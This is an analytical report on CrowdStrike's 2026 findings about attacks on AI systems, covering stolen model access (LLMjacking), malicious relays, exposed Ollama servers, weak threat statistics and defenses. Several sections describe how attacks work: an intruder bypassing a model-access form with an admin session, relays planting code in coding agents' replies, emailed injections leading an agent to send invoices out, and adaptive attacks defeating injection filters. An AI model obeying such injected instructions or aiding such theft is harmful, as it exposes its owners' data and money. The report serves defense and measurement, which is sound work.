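Claude 2 is long out of date, but the method works with a newer model's price and limits. The bill changes in proportion to the price, and a higher limit allows a proportionally larger bill.

Few thieves are likely to find enough customers to stay at the limit day and night. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers ran 100 million tokens through it. That would have cost $1,600 at Claude 2's average price, but the strangers were using GPT-5.4, which has its own price.

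Real bills can be much higher. Kirk reports that a software architect received a $25,000 bill in April 2026, and that another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. At Brucato's maximum rate, charges would reach the first amount in about 13 hours and the second in about three weeks. Kirk does not say whether the provider forgave either bill.

The owner can also lose access to the model. If a thief uses up the shop's limit, the shop's email agent can't get answers until the limit resets.

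### What else may be exposed

The damage beyond the usage bill depends on which credential was stolen. A key that works only for a model may expose little else, but a cloud key can give a thief access to whatever else its owner is allowed to use. Sysdig warns that people who buy stolen access may have further plans for the victim.

Some companies run models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet, so an attacker doesn't need a key. The decoy servers in *OllamaDrama* (2026) imitated this mistake. Attackers tried to mine cryptocurrency on them and to make them request cloud credentials from the internal network. Some also tried to extract credentials through the model using prompt injection.

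Buyers take risks too, because whoever runs a relay can read everything that passes through it. Liu and colleagues tested 428 relays, 28 of them paid and the rest free. Nine inserted malicious code into the model's replies to a coding agent. The researchers also planted Amazon credentials in the traffic, and someone used them after they passed through 17 of the relays. These relays were not necessarily selling stolen access, but a buyer has little way to tell whether a relay is.

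Stolen access can also mislead investigators. If a criminal uses the shop's key to write malware, the provider's records point to the shop.

### The keys CrowdStrike leaked on purpose

In September 2025, malware called ShaiHulud began spreading through npm. It steals credentials and uses any package-publishing tokens it finds to infect more packages. In November, attackers compromised 690 packages to distribute a new version. CrowdStrike's 2026 report includes one observation of its own, from a decoy cloud environment the company set up to see what people do with stolen credentials. CrowdStrike put credentials for the decoy in a public GitHub repository.

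One intruder surveyed the account and then tried to call a Claude 3 model in seven regions. Brucato had seen similar behavior in 2024, when Claude 3 was new and Amazon offered Bedrock in seven regions. The intruder may have been using a script from that time, although the matching number could be a coincidence.

One case can show that someone who finds a cloud key on GitHub may look for a language model, but not how often this happens. CrowdStrike has not published how long it left the credentials up, how many other people used them or what those people wanted. Those details matter because the person looking for Claude would be an exception if a hundred others had come to mine cryptocurrency, whereas model access would look like a common goal if only two others had come.

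CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether any of the calls worked, or whether the intruder meant to use the model or sell access to it. Because the company leaked these credentials itself, the case is not evidence of what ShaiHulud's operators did with the credentials they stole.

The analysts put the observation under attackers' use of AI rather than "Threats to AI systems". That is defensible, since the intruder wanted a model to use or sell and did nothing to change how it behaved. But as a result, the 2026 report's section on AI as a target has no case of stolen model access.

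### Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes

The August follow-up describes a May 2026 case in much more detail. An intruder, probably after money, used a cloud identity with a long-term access key, which works until someone cancels it. CrowdStrike doesn't name the cloud service, but the main command for calling models is the one Brucato recorded on Bedrock.

The intruder first checked whose account it was, then sent trial requests to see whether the identity could start servers, without starting any. Attempts to call a model failed, and one error message showed that the account hadn't completed a required form about its intended use of the models.

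To get past this, the intruder created a temporary session, named it to look like an ordinary login, and attached a policy granting administrator access. The intruder then probably logged in to the service's web console and submitted the form. In 2024, Brucato had called such forms a speed bump for attackers and warned against treating them as a security measure.

CrowdStrike says the new credentials had the same permissions as the compromised user, though it also writes of "elevated access", and SiliconANGLE describes this step as raising the identity to administrator. If the permissions were the same, the intruder gained no new powers and probably used the session mainly to get into the web console. The stolen identity must already have been able to do nearly everything the campaign needed.

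The missing form also suggests that the victim had not been using at least some of these models. An organization could therefore suffer LLMjacking without running any AI of its own, as long as its cloud provider offers models that an intruder can turn on.

Once access was open, the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second, before the service began throttling them. Only a small number appear in the logs after that. Most looked like requests from a relay's customers, because they varied in length and went to many models and regions. The intruder also sent very short messages, mostly to one large model in one region, apparently to check that the service was still working. A relay with customers already waiting would explain both patterns and why the requests started so suddenly.

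CrowdStrike says in its blog post that the campaign had "large-scale financial and operational impact", but gives no amount. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, noted that the full report doesn't give one either.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the cost. If each request had 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, it would cost two cents at Claude 2's prices, and 200,000 requests would cost $4,000. But those requests would total 300 million tokens, 75 times as many as Brucato's limits would allow in two minutes across four regions. Under those limits, the two minutes would have cost about $64.

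The real account may have had higher limits, and spreading requests over many models would have raised the total. But CrowdStrike also saw a wide range of error messages, and rejected requests presumably cost nothing. Unless the later requests were unusually expensive, the high volume of requests is better evidence of demand for stolen access than of a large loss.

CrowdStrike discusses the case under "Cost Harvesting", a MITRE ATLAS technique that it defines as running up a victim's AI costs to cause financial harm. A reseller has no reason to want that, because an owner who notices a huge bill will cancel the key.

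### What other researchers measured

There seems to be no public count of stolen keys in use. Other researchers have measured parts of the market for cheap or unauthorized access, and much of what they found did not depend on stolen credentials.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy AI servers for Pillar Security and traced some of the attacks on them to silver.inc, a marketplace that resells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% off. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that turns free chatbots into a service other programs can use. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 bought through relays with the official services.

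| Source | What the researchers measured | Role of stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fogel | 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026 | Small, because attackers mainly sought servers with no login |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 million tokens through one leaked key; about 2 billion through poorly secured decoy relays | Central to the first figure, though the researchers leaked the key themselves |
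| Kirk | Credentials from 5,871 infected machines | Central, but the data also covers accounts unrelated to AI |
| Hou and colleagues | 513 projects that repackage free access, 93% of them created in 2026 | Small, because most rely on free access and break the providers' terms |
| *What the Middleman Delivers* | 20 relays, ten of them cheaper than the official services | Unknown |

Cohen and Fogel's total of 35,000 sessions includes more than attempts to steal model access. They call silver.inc an LLMjacking operation, but by late January, 60% of the traffic to their decoys came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers.

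Liu and colleagues' leaked key is the closest match to CrowdStrike's decoy. People used it heavily, but the researchers had posted it where likely buyers would see it, in Chinese forums and chat groups popular with relay operators, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026). A key left in an obscure repository might attract far less use. The provider's records also couldn't show whether a relay operator, someone further along a chain of relays or an unrelated stranger had used the key.

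Cheap access isn't necessarily stolen either. Kirk found that a service called Poison Claude, which had nearly 900 active users, got its access by collecting the $100 credits that Amazon gives new customers. That is still abuse, but Amazon bears the cost rather than its customers.

Some relays appear to overcharge their buyers. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

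### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In 2025, an intruder stole credentials belonging to Drift, a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, and used them to reach other software. Drift's owner, Salesloft, markets it as an AI chat agent. Drift connects to a company's other business applications, such as its customer database, using OAuth tokens, which let one application access another without a password.

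CrowdStrike says an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub and cloud environments between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for customers' Drift connections. The intruder used the tokens to copy data from those customers' other applications. In one case, the intruder also tried to get into a customer's user accounts with credentials that probably came from the copied data.

Most of the affected organizations CrowdStrike observed were IT service companies, and several well-known security companies disclosed that they were affected too. CrowdStrike could not determine who was responsible. It had seen no attempt to make money from the thefts, and thought the intruder's long stay and choice of targets looked more like the work of a state than of criminals.

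CrowdStrike classifies the case as a supply chain attack and doesn't describe it as an attack on AI. This seems right, because the intruder got into the customers' applications through a supplier they trusted, and the tokens would have worked just as well if Drift had been a calendar or survey tool. CrowdStrike's account doesn't mention the intruder sending a prompt or using Drift's AI.

The case is still relevant to AI agents because an agent needs a credential for each system it uses. Giving agents more work therefore tends to mean storing more tokens with their suppliers. A break-in at one supplier can then expose data at hundreds of customers, even if every model involved works correctly.

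## How fast attacks on AI are growing, and how well this is measured

The cases so far show how people attack AI systems, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. Nearly all of the large growth figures in CrowdStrike's publicity measure something other than attacks on AI.

A headline about AI threats can refer to attackers' use of AI, attacks on AI systems, or the number of AI systems open to attack. If a shop puts a second email agent online, the number open to attack goes up by one, even if nobody ever attacks that agent. All three are probably rising, but a rise in one is poor evidence of how fast the others are rising.

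### What the 89% figure counts

The best-known statistic in the February report is an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025. CrowdStrike counted attacks by groups that use AI, apparently even when the attack itself didn't involve AI. If a gang had a chatbot write one script and then broke into 50 companies, all 50 break-ins would probably count. A subheading in CrowdStrike's press release shortened the description to "AI-enabled attacks", which suggests that every attack involved AI.

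A chart in the report supports the broader reading. CrowdStrike presents it as a count of AI threats at successive stages of an attack, with four named groups and four percentage increases. One increase, 134%, matches the growth given elsewhere in the report for all intrusions by the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER, which rose from about 85 in 2024 to 198 in 2025. Another, 109%, fits CrowdStrike's statement that the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA doubled its activity. The percentages are therefore probably growth rates for everything these groups did, with or without AI.

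It is also hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused. Analysts have more chances to catch a group using AI if the group attacks often, so groups whose attacks increased in 2025 were more likely to be classed as AI-enabled. A fairer test would compare AI-enabled groups with groups that don't use AI, but CrowdStrike gives no growth figure for the latter.

CrowdStrike's analysts describe one case in which AI made little difference. The Russian group FANCY BEAR built malware called LAMEHUG that prompted a language model for commands to collect documents. CrowdStrike found it was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

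A single busy group can also shift the total. According to CrowdStrike, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounted for 44% of all intrusions at technology companies in the year to June 2026, largely through its fraudulent IT workers.

When CrowdStrike repeated the 89% figure in August, it added that attackers had used AI to "directly target AI infrastructure", which the figure doesn't measure.

### The missing count of attacks on AI

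The February report's section on threats to AI has no total for 2024 or 2025, so readers can't calculate a growth rate from it. The closest figure to a total is the more than 90 customers affected by the Nx malware, which comes from one incident in one month.

CrowdStrike's report also has no example of an attack on a model or its training data, though attacks on models do happen. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of an incident response company owned by Google, covers attempts to copy valuable models. In what Mandiant calls a distillation attack, someone extracts a model's proprietary knowledge, typically by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

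CrowdStrike's software would have little chance of detecting a distillation attack, because it runs mainly on customers' machines and the evidence is in the model operator's records.

### What customer data can and can't show

Even an accurate count of attacks on a company's customers is hard to turn into a trend. Imagine a security company with these results:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
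| Customers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Customers running AI agents | 200 | 900 |
| Customers whose agents someone attacked | 10 | 30 |
| Share of all customers | 1% | 2% |
| Share of customers running agents | 5% | 3.3% |

The company could truthfully say that attacks on AI agents had tripled, that the risk to an average customer had doubled, or that the risk to a customer with agents had fallen by a third. CrowdStrike's growth figures are like the first statement. Its two reports don't give the number of customers behind the counts or the number of AI systems those customers ran.

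Counts also rise when a company gets better at finding attacks. CrowdStrike acknowledges this for cloud break-ins, attributing the 2025 increase partly to its own threat hunting. That year it also extended its OverWatch service to data from other companies' security products. CrowdStrike says its hunters' work led to more than a million new detections and possible preventions for Falcon in the year to June 2026. Any of these changes could have added attacks that the company would have missed a year earlier, and it doesn't estimate how many.

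Other attacks are probably missing from the count entirely. A hijacked agent like the building firm's may leave nothing for Falcon to detect, so the count could be least complete for prompt injection.

### How 42% changed its meaning

The February press release misstates a figure from the full report, so it is worth finding a statistic in the report before using it. In the report, CrowdStrike says the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers exploit before public disclosure, rose 42% between 2024 and 2025, but the press release says attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

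The press release misstated a 42% growth rate as the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited early, and that share is not credible. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) says CrowdStrike counted 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025. If attackers had exploited 42% of those early, there would have been more than 20,000 zero-days in a year, but the full report mentions dozens.

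The 42% in the press release could refer to the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, which would at least be possible, but the report doesn't say that either. The mistake isn't about AI, but it appears in the same list of highlights as the claim that attackers injected malicious prompts at more than 90 organizations, which also goes further than the report.

### A new edition with a wider scope

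The August report covers July 2025 to June 2026, so half of its period overlaps with the February report's. CrowdStrike notes on its web page that some of the August report's figures cover only part of those 12 months. Comparing the two reports therefore doesn't show clearly how much changed from one period to the next.

CrowdStrike also widened its count of intrusions in the 2026 edition to include automated attacks. Earlier editions covered only interactive intrusions, in which a person works inside the victim's network. Intrusions rose by about 4% on the wider definition, after a 27% rise on the narrower one in the previous edition. CrowdStrike attributes the slower growth to attackers investing more in complex campaigns and relying less on crude, high-volume ones. SiliconANGLE reported this explanation and noted that the count had changed.

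The 4% is hard to interpret without knowing whether CrowdStrike also added automated attacks to the earlier year's figure. If it didn't, the two years aren't comparable, and the number of interactive intrusions may well have fallen.

The 4% rise in intrusions overall also looks odd next to the 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI. Both could be right, since they cover different periods and may use different definitions of an attack. But if the two figures are comparable, either those groups started from a small share of the total or other groups became less active. A reader who saw only the 89% would probably imagine a much larger rise in attacks overall.

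### The 16% for access to AI models

The August report does include some numbers that appear to be about attacks on AI. CrowdStrike matched the behavior it observed to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue and found that 16% of the techniques were ways of getting access to a model. Another 8% came under "impact", which includes sabotaging an AI system or running up its owner's bill.

However, CrowdStrike used the catalogue for attackers' own use of AI as well as for attacks on AI. In the cases CrowdStrike saw, attackers most often used AI by getting a generative model to write malicious code or commands. Doing that with an ordinary chatbot account isn't an attack on the chatbot.

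The percentages are also shares of techniques, and one attack can involve several. The May case of stolen model access could count three times, for the stolen account, the access to a model and the costs. CrowdStrike doesn't give the total number of techniques it observed. The 16% could be eight out of 50 or 800 out of 5,000. CrowdStrike also gives no earlier percentage, so the figure can't show growth.

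Even the examples fit the category poorly. One is the malicious MCP configuration that a decoy server captured. In the other, an intruder exploited a flaw in a customer's AI-related server software and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Neither description includes access to a model.

### The 171% rise in cloud crime

CrowdStrike also reports that "cloud-conscious" activity by criminals rose 171% over the year. It uses this term for attackers who understand cloud services and deliberately exploit them. Its press release lists the figure under the heading "Adversaries Follow AI into the Cloud".

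Misuse of language models is one of the activities behind the 171%. The others include stealing credentials, mining cryptocurrency and targeting digital money. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the share for each.

One of its main examples is SLIM SPIDER, a criminal group that broke into the cloud systems of a Brazilian financial institution in March 2026, looking for cryptocurrency and access to instant payments. The only AI in this case was a model that the group's control panel used to sort possible targets into categories such as banking and payments. The case counts as cloud crime, but it isn't evidence that attackers are going into the cloud because AI systems are there.

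### Detection leads triggered by AI agents

The 2.5 figure in the August report is the easiest to misread. It concerns detection leads, which are signals that CrowdStrike's hunters examine as possibly malicious. Either a person at a keyboard or an AI agent running commands can trigger one.

In the full report, CrowdStrike says leads triggered by agents are now arriving at 2.5 times the rate of leads triggered by people, which would mean 250 leads from agents for every 100 from people. In its press release, CrowdStrike says instead that agent-triggered leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of the others, which could be true even if agents still triggered only a small share. For example, if leads from people rose from 100 to 110 and leads from agents rose from 10 to 12.5, the growth rates would be 10% and 25%.

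The first reading is probably correct. CrowdStrike's blog post also describes a level, although its phrase "2.5x more" literally means three and a half times as many. Expert Insights reports a level too, but dates it to the first quarter of 2026, so the ratio may not hold for the full year.

Neither version is a count of attacks. CrowdStrike's hunters get more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year. That works out at roughly 142,000 leads for each notification:

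14 million × 365 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 142,000

Most leads never become a warning to a customer. But more than one lead in 142,000 may be part of an attack, because many leads may belong to the same incident.

Some of the events CrowdStrike detects may be related to testing rather than attacks, as many were with a Linux flaw called CopyFail. After a researcher published exploit code for the flaw in April 2026, CrowdStrike saw people running the code on many customers' machines. About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were related to testing.

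Agents probably generate many harmless leads too. A coding agent may search folders, read configuration files and run dozens of commands in a few minutes, which can look like an intruder exploring a machine. CrowdStrike says in the blog post that widespread AI use is increasing the number of signals and making it harder to tell malicious activity from normal AI activity.

Expert Insights went too far in reporting that agents had overtaken people as the leading source of risky behavior on company machines. The ratio is better evidence that CrowdStrike's customers now use agents heavily. The ratio would help measure attacks on AI if CrowdStrike published how many of the agent-triggered leads turned out to be malicious and how many of those involved a manipulated agent.

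### Counting exposed AI servers

Researchers outside CrowdStrike have tried to count AI systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Many of these researchers look for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer.

The researchers mostly rely on Shodan and Censys, two companies that continually scan the internet and let people search the results. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) found 22 times as many servers as Cisco's security researchers had found with the same Shodan search seven months earlier. Censys' *Ollama Drama* and longform.social (2026) give two other counts.

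| Date | Who counted | Where they searched | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco | Shodan | 1,139 |
| About the same time | Censys | Censys | About 10,600 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | longform.social | Shodan and Censys | About 25,000 to 30,000 |

The 22-fold rise is almost certainly an overestimate. Censys found about nine times as many servers as Cisco did at around the same time, so Cisco's search must have missed most of them. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognizing Ollama, but doesn't think this can explain the whole increase. If we start from Censys's figure instead, the number of exposed servers still grew fast, by a factor of about two and a half in eight months.

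Even this estimate is shaky, because some of the servers are decoys. Over 70% of the Ollama machines Censys found on Amazon's network were running 49 or more services each, while none on the network of Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys set up by researchers and excluded every machine with more than 45 services. If the 2026 counts include such decoys, part of the apparent growth comes from more people studying attacks.

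SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between the security company and Censys, found a much higher number of servers. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, it found 175,000, nearly a third of them in China. One possible reason for the difference is that a long-running scan adds up servers that were never all online at once. On 48% of the servers, the model could call tools, for example to run code or fetch live data. These servers are more worrying because a stranger could use them to take actions as well as write text.

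longform.social also counted about 63,000 installations of Open WebUI, a program that gives people a chat page for their own models. It identified them by the title of the web page. A title proves that a page is reachable, but a visitor may still need a password to get any further.

These scans support CrowdStrike's claim that the attack surface is growing. They provide little evidence about attacks, since an exposed server may be online for months without being misused. They also cover only AI that people host themselves. A scan for Ollama wouldn't find the shop's email agent, because it uses a provider's model, yet anyone who knows the shop's email address can send the agent a prompt.

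### Counting vulnerabilities

The number of known software flaws is also rising quickly. According to Expert Insights, CrowdStrike's count of 48,000 for 2025 was 20% higher than the year before. By the August report, the 2026 count had reached 43,000, up 62% year on year. June 2026 alone accounted for 7,400, almost double the number for June 2025.

These totals cover all software, from web browsers to factory equipment, so they can't show whether AI products are becoming more vulnerable. CrowdStrike thinks the most advanced models are probably adding to the number of disclosed flaws by helping people find them, including people who are trying to get them fixed. That increase would come from the use of AI rather than from flaws in AI products.

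VulnCheck's count of 12 exploited Langflow flaws covers only one AI product. A similar count for all AI software would be more useful than the overall total, but someone would have to decide what qualifies as AI software, which gets harder as ordinary products add AI features.

### What breach studies found

Studies of actual break-ins come closer to measuring harm. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from police forces, insurers, investigators and others. Mandiant draws on its own investigations, which it says took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies breached organizations for a report sponsored by IBM (2026).

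| Study | Sample | Period | Main finding on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from almost 100 contributors | November 2024 to October 2025 | Attackers use AI at many stages, mostly for familiar techniques |
| Mandiant | Its own incident investigations | 2025 | 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI |
| IBM | 602 organizations that had breaches | March 2025 to February 2026 | More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications |

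Verizon's sample is by far the broadest. Verizon says that a single security company can describe its own cases in great detail, and that Verizon combines many sources to get closer to the full picture. Unlike CrowdStrike's charts, Verizon's also show how uncertain each figure is.

But Verizon's main finding on AI is about how attackers use it. The typical attacker sought AI help with 15 different techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques rare in existing malware. This is consistent with the CrowdStrike analysts' view that AI has mostly strengthened old methods.

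Some of this evidence comes from a much narrower source than the 22,000 breaches. Anthropic (2026) says it contributed results from a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so they may not be typical even of the accounts it bans, and they can't represent attackers who use other companies' models or no AI at all.

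Verizon also found that software flaws were the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches, while stolen credentials fell to 13%. The share of breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, reached 48%. Several of the incidents CrowdStrike describes, including those involving Langflow and Mastra, fit these trends, but so do many attacks on companies with no AI.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also reports that employees' use of AI tools their company hadn't approved tripled to 45%. Verizon links this exposure to data leaks, which can happen without an attacker if an employee pastes confidential material into a chatbot.

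Mandiant's investigators concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and failures in how organizations run their systems. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that AI transformed attacks in 2025, but it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's individual cases. Mandiant also saw attackers steal credentials for AI services and investigated QUIETVAULT, malware that used an AI tool on the victim's machine to look for GitHub and npm tokens.

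That description closely matches the Nx malware. If it is the same program, CrowdStrike and Mandiant are reporting the same incident, and treating their reports as separate evidence would count it twice.

### Criticism of AI threat statistics

Some critics object to how people report the statistics. In the personal blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, jcmunera (2026) argues that AI speeds up familiar attacks but is not itself the attacker, and urges people to read Verizon's data carefully. jcmunera treats Verizon's report as one of the few that people in the security industry can agree on. The same objection applies to CrowdStrike's 89%, which readers could easily take as growth caused by AI.

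CrowdStrike said that the plateau in intrusions, which rose 4%, didn't mean attackers had lost interest or organizations were safer. That may be true, but the company then treats a large rise as evidence of a growing threat and a small one as evidence of a more mature threat. It would be useful to know what result it would treat as evidence of improvement.

Opinion surveys need the same care. HaystackID (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87% of organizations called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of the past year. The respondents had presumably read many of the same headlines. Their answers are good evidence of what worries them, but not of how many attacks took place.

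### IBM's rise from 13% to over 20%

IBM's study has the closest thing to a growth rate for attacks on AI. In the 2025 edition, the first to study AI security, 13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications (IBM, 2025). A year later, more than 20% did. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that the 2025 sample had 600 organizations. In samples of that size, the increase would be from about 78 organizations to more than 120, which chance alone would rarely produce if the samples were random.

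The samples aren't random and include only organizations that had a breach, so the result doesn't mean that a fifth of all organizations had their AI attacked. It is also a share, so it could rise because other kinds of breach became less common. If the proportion of these organizations running AI applications grew by about half between the two studies, the risk to each organization with AI may not have changed.

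IBM separately reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, a 56% increase. Most of these breaches involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. This supports the direction of CrowdStrike's 89% figure, and is arguably a better measure because it covers AI's role in the breaches themselves. But it relies on organizations knowing whether an attacker used AI, and often they can't tell. For example, a well-written phishing email could come from a language model or a person.

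The causes IBM found for breaches of AI systems are similar to those in CrowdStrike's cases. The most common were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (also 27%). Google Cloud similarly reports that the most pressing problems in Mandiant's work with clients usually came from basic setup mistakes and rarely from new kinds of attack specific to AI.

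These causes also make the 20% harder to interpret. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says the study is based on interviews, so the result depends partly on what the organizations count as a breach targeting AI. A company that left an AI application's customer records open to the internet might well report such a breach, even if the intruder was just looking for unprotected data and didn't know the records belonged to an AI system.

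## Which defenses fit which attacks

Most of the attacks in CrowdStrike's report started with a problem security teams have dealt with for years, such as a poisoned package, a missing login check or a stolen key. Ordinary security practice would have stopped or contained many of them. It is much less effective against prompt injection, where an organization mostly has to limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

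### What CrowdStrike recommends

CrowdStrike's two pages of recommendations begin with AI. They advise organizations to monitor how employees use AI tools, enforce access controls, and classify data so that sensitive material doesn't leak. Organizations that build their own AI applications should protect them while they're running from prompt injection and similar attacks. CrowdStrike also recommends assessing vendors' security, and requiring secure settings and vulnerability checks for new AI products and the software they depend on.

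Some of CrowdStrike's other advice also applies to AI. To protect software supply chains, it recommends hardening developers' systems, enforcing code signing, validating dependencies and scanning packages for anomalies. It also recommends "least privilege" for non-human accounts, which means giving the accounts that programs use only the access they need. An AI agent's account is an obvious candidate for this.

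This advice is sensible, but CrowdStrike doesn't match it to the attacks in the report. Classifying data, for example, could help stop an employee from pasting customer records into a chatbot, but it wouldn't have kept attackers out of a Langflow server.

The table matches each of five attacks to one or two controls. The matches are inferences from how the attacks worked, not test results.

| Attack | Control | Step it would have interrupted | What it would have missed |
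|---|---|---|---|
| Nx prompts | Turn off package install scripts | The malware starting, so it could neither steal credentials nor prompt an AI tool | Malicious code that runs when a developer uses the package |
| Hidden instructions in an email | Let the agent send files only to approved addresses | The invoices leaving the building firm | False statements in a summary or reply |
| Langflow | Install version 1.3.0 promptly and keep the server off the public internet | A stranger running code without logging in | Later flaws, if an intruder can still reach the server |
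| postmark-mcp | Allow only connectors that someone has checked with the service's owner | A developer installing the fake | A genuine connector that attackers poison later |
| Stolen model access | Use short-lived keys and cap requests and spending | A thief using an old key or running up a large bill | A thief who uses a fresh key at once and stays under the cap |

### Package checks and patches

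Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Nx and Mastra malware, though not postmark-mcp. Some legitimate packages need these scripts, so a company has to allow exceptions.

Code signing would have helped with Nx, whose malicious versions lacked the usual signed provenance, but only if companies had enforced the check themselves. A signature shows only who published a package and how, so the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the one that copied people's email.

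Companies can also wait a day before installing any new version. This would have protected them from the malicious Nx and Mastra packages, since npm removed the last of the Nx packages within twelve hours and Mastra dealt with its own in under six. A day would have been too short for postmark-mcp, whose malicious version was out for eight days before Koi's report.

Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. In March 2026, attackers began trying to exploit a Langflow flaw 20 hours after the developers disclosed it. A company could delay routine updates and install security fixes immediately, but then someone has to tell the two apart, and an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

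The most detailed official advice on connectors is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It warns about "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name, as happened with postmark-mcp. It recommends that organizations keep an allow list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. Specifying versions matters because a company that had approved postmark-mcp by name alone could have moved from a harmless version to the malicious one without anyone approving the change.

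Restricting the fake connector's network access would probably not have worked. The connector had to reach Postmark to do its job, and Postmark's own service would have delivered the extra copies.

Patching Langflow promptly would have been enough at first, because the fix came out 12 days before the first known attack. CrowdStrike's patching advice focuses on network equipment such as VPNs and firewalls, while its AI advice is to check new products for vulnerabilities. Someone following both could easily overlook a Langflow server that a data science team set up a year ago. Attackers had exploited 12 Langflow flaws by August 2026, and a check at installation would have missed any that researchers had not yet found.

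### Expiring keys and spending limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is done. In the Nx incident, most of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked when the second wave of leaks began, more than a day after the theft. Tokens with a 24-hour lifetime would have expired by then.

A thief who knew the tokens would expire might have moved faster, though. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Expiry dates work best against thieves who collect credentials and use or sell them later, a common practice in the market for stolen model access.

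A key's permissions matter as much as its lifespan. In the May 2026 case, the attacker could apparently use the stolen identity to get an administrator session and turn on models the identity's owner had not been using. An identity that could only read one storage folder would not have allowed this, even with a key that never expired.

Spending limits restrict the loss when other defenses fail. At the worst-case rate Brucato calculated for Claude 2, $46,080 a day, a thief would use up a $200 daily cap in just over six minutes. The provider has to enforce the cap automatically, because an email warning would probably arrive too late to stop an intruder who sends nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If the shop's email agent uses the same account, it also stops working when the thief reaches the cap. Separate limits for each application would reduce that problem.

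### Why filters fail against attackers who adapt

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the Langflow patch. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that it may never have one. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, but its fix doesn't work on language models. David C therefore advises organizations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product will eliminate.

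The most obvious defense is a filter that blocks incoming text that looks like an injection. A simple filter searches for known phrases, and a more advanced one uses a model trained on examples of attacks. Developers can also mark outside text in the prompt as data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text.

Filters often do well in tests because the tests reuse the same attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the attacker adapts. A language model plants an instruction in something an agent will read, such as a hotel review, and is told only how often the agent followed it. The model then guesses what kind of defense is in place, rewrites the instruction and tries again, for a small number of rounds. A real attacker could do much the same, because the model never sees the agent's code or the defense.

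The researchers tested ten defenses on five models. On an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, five of the defenses stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks, but only one of the five, Progent, remained effective when the attacker adapted. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on that agent, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

The 28% is evidence that a score against fixed attacks can be badly misleading. It is not a good estimate for newer agents, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

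Earlier work supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using both human and automated attackers. Some tests of this kind give the attacker the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defense, which few criminals would have. Ma and colleagues' attacker had none of these and still got past most of the defenses that had looked strongest.

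*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets over hundreds of rounds. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine combinations of defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, though Claude took longer.

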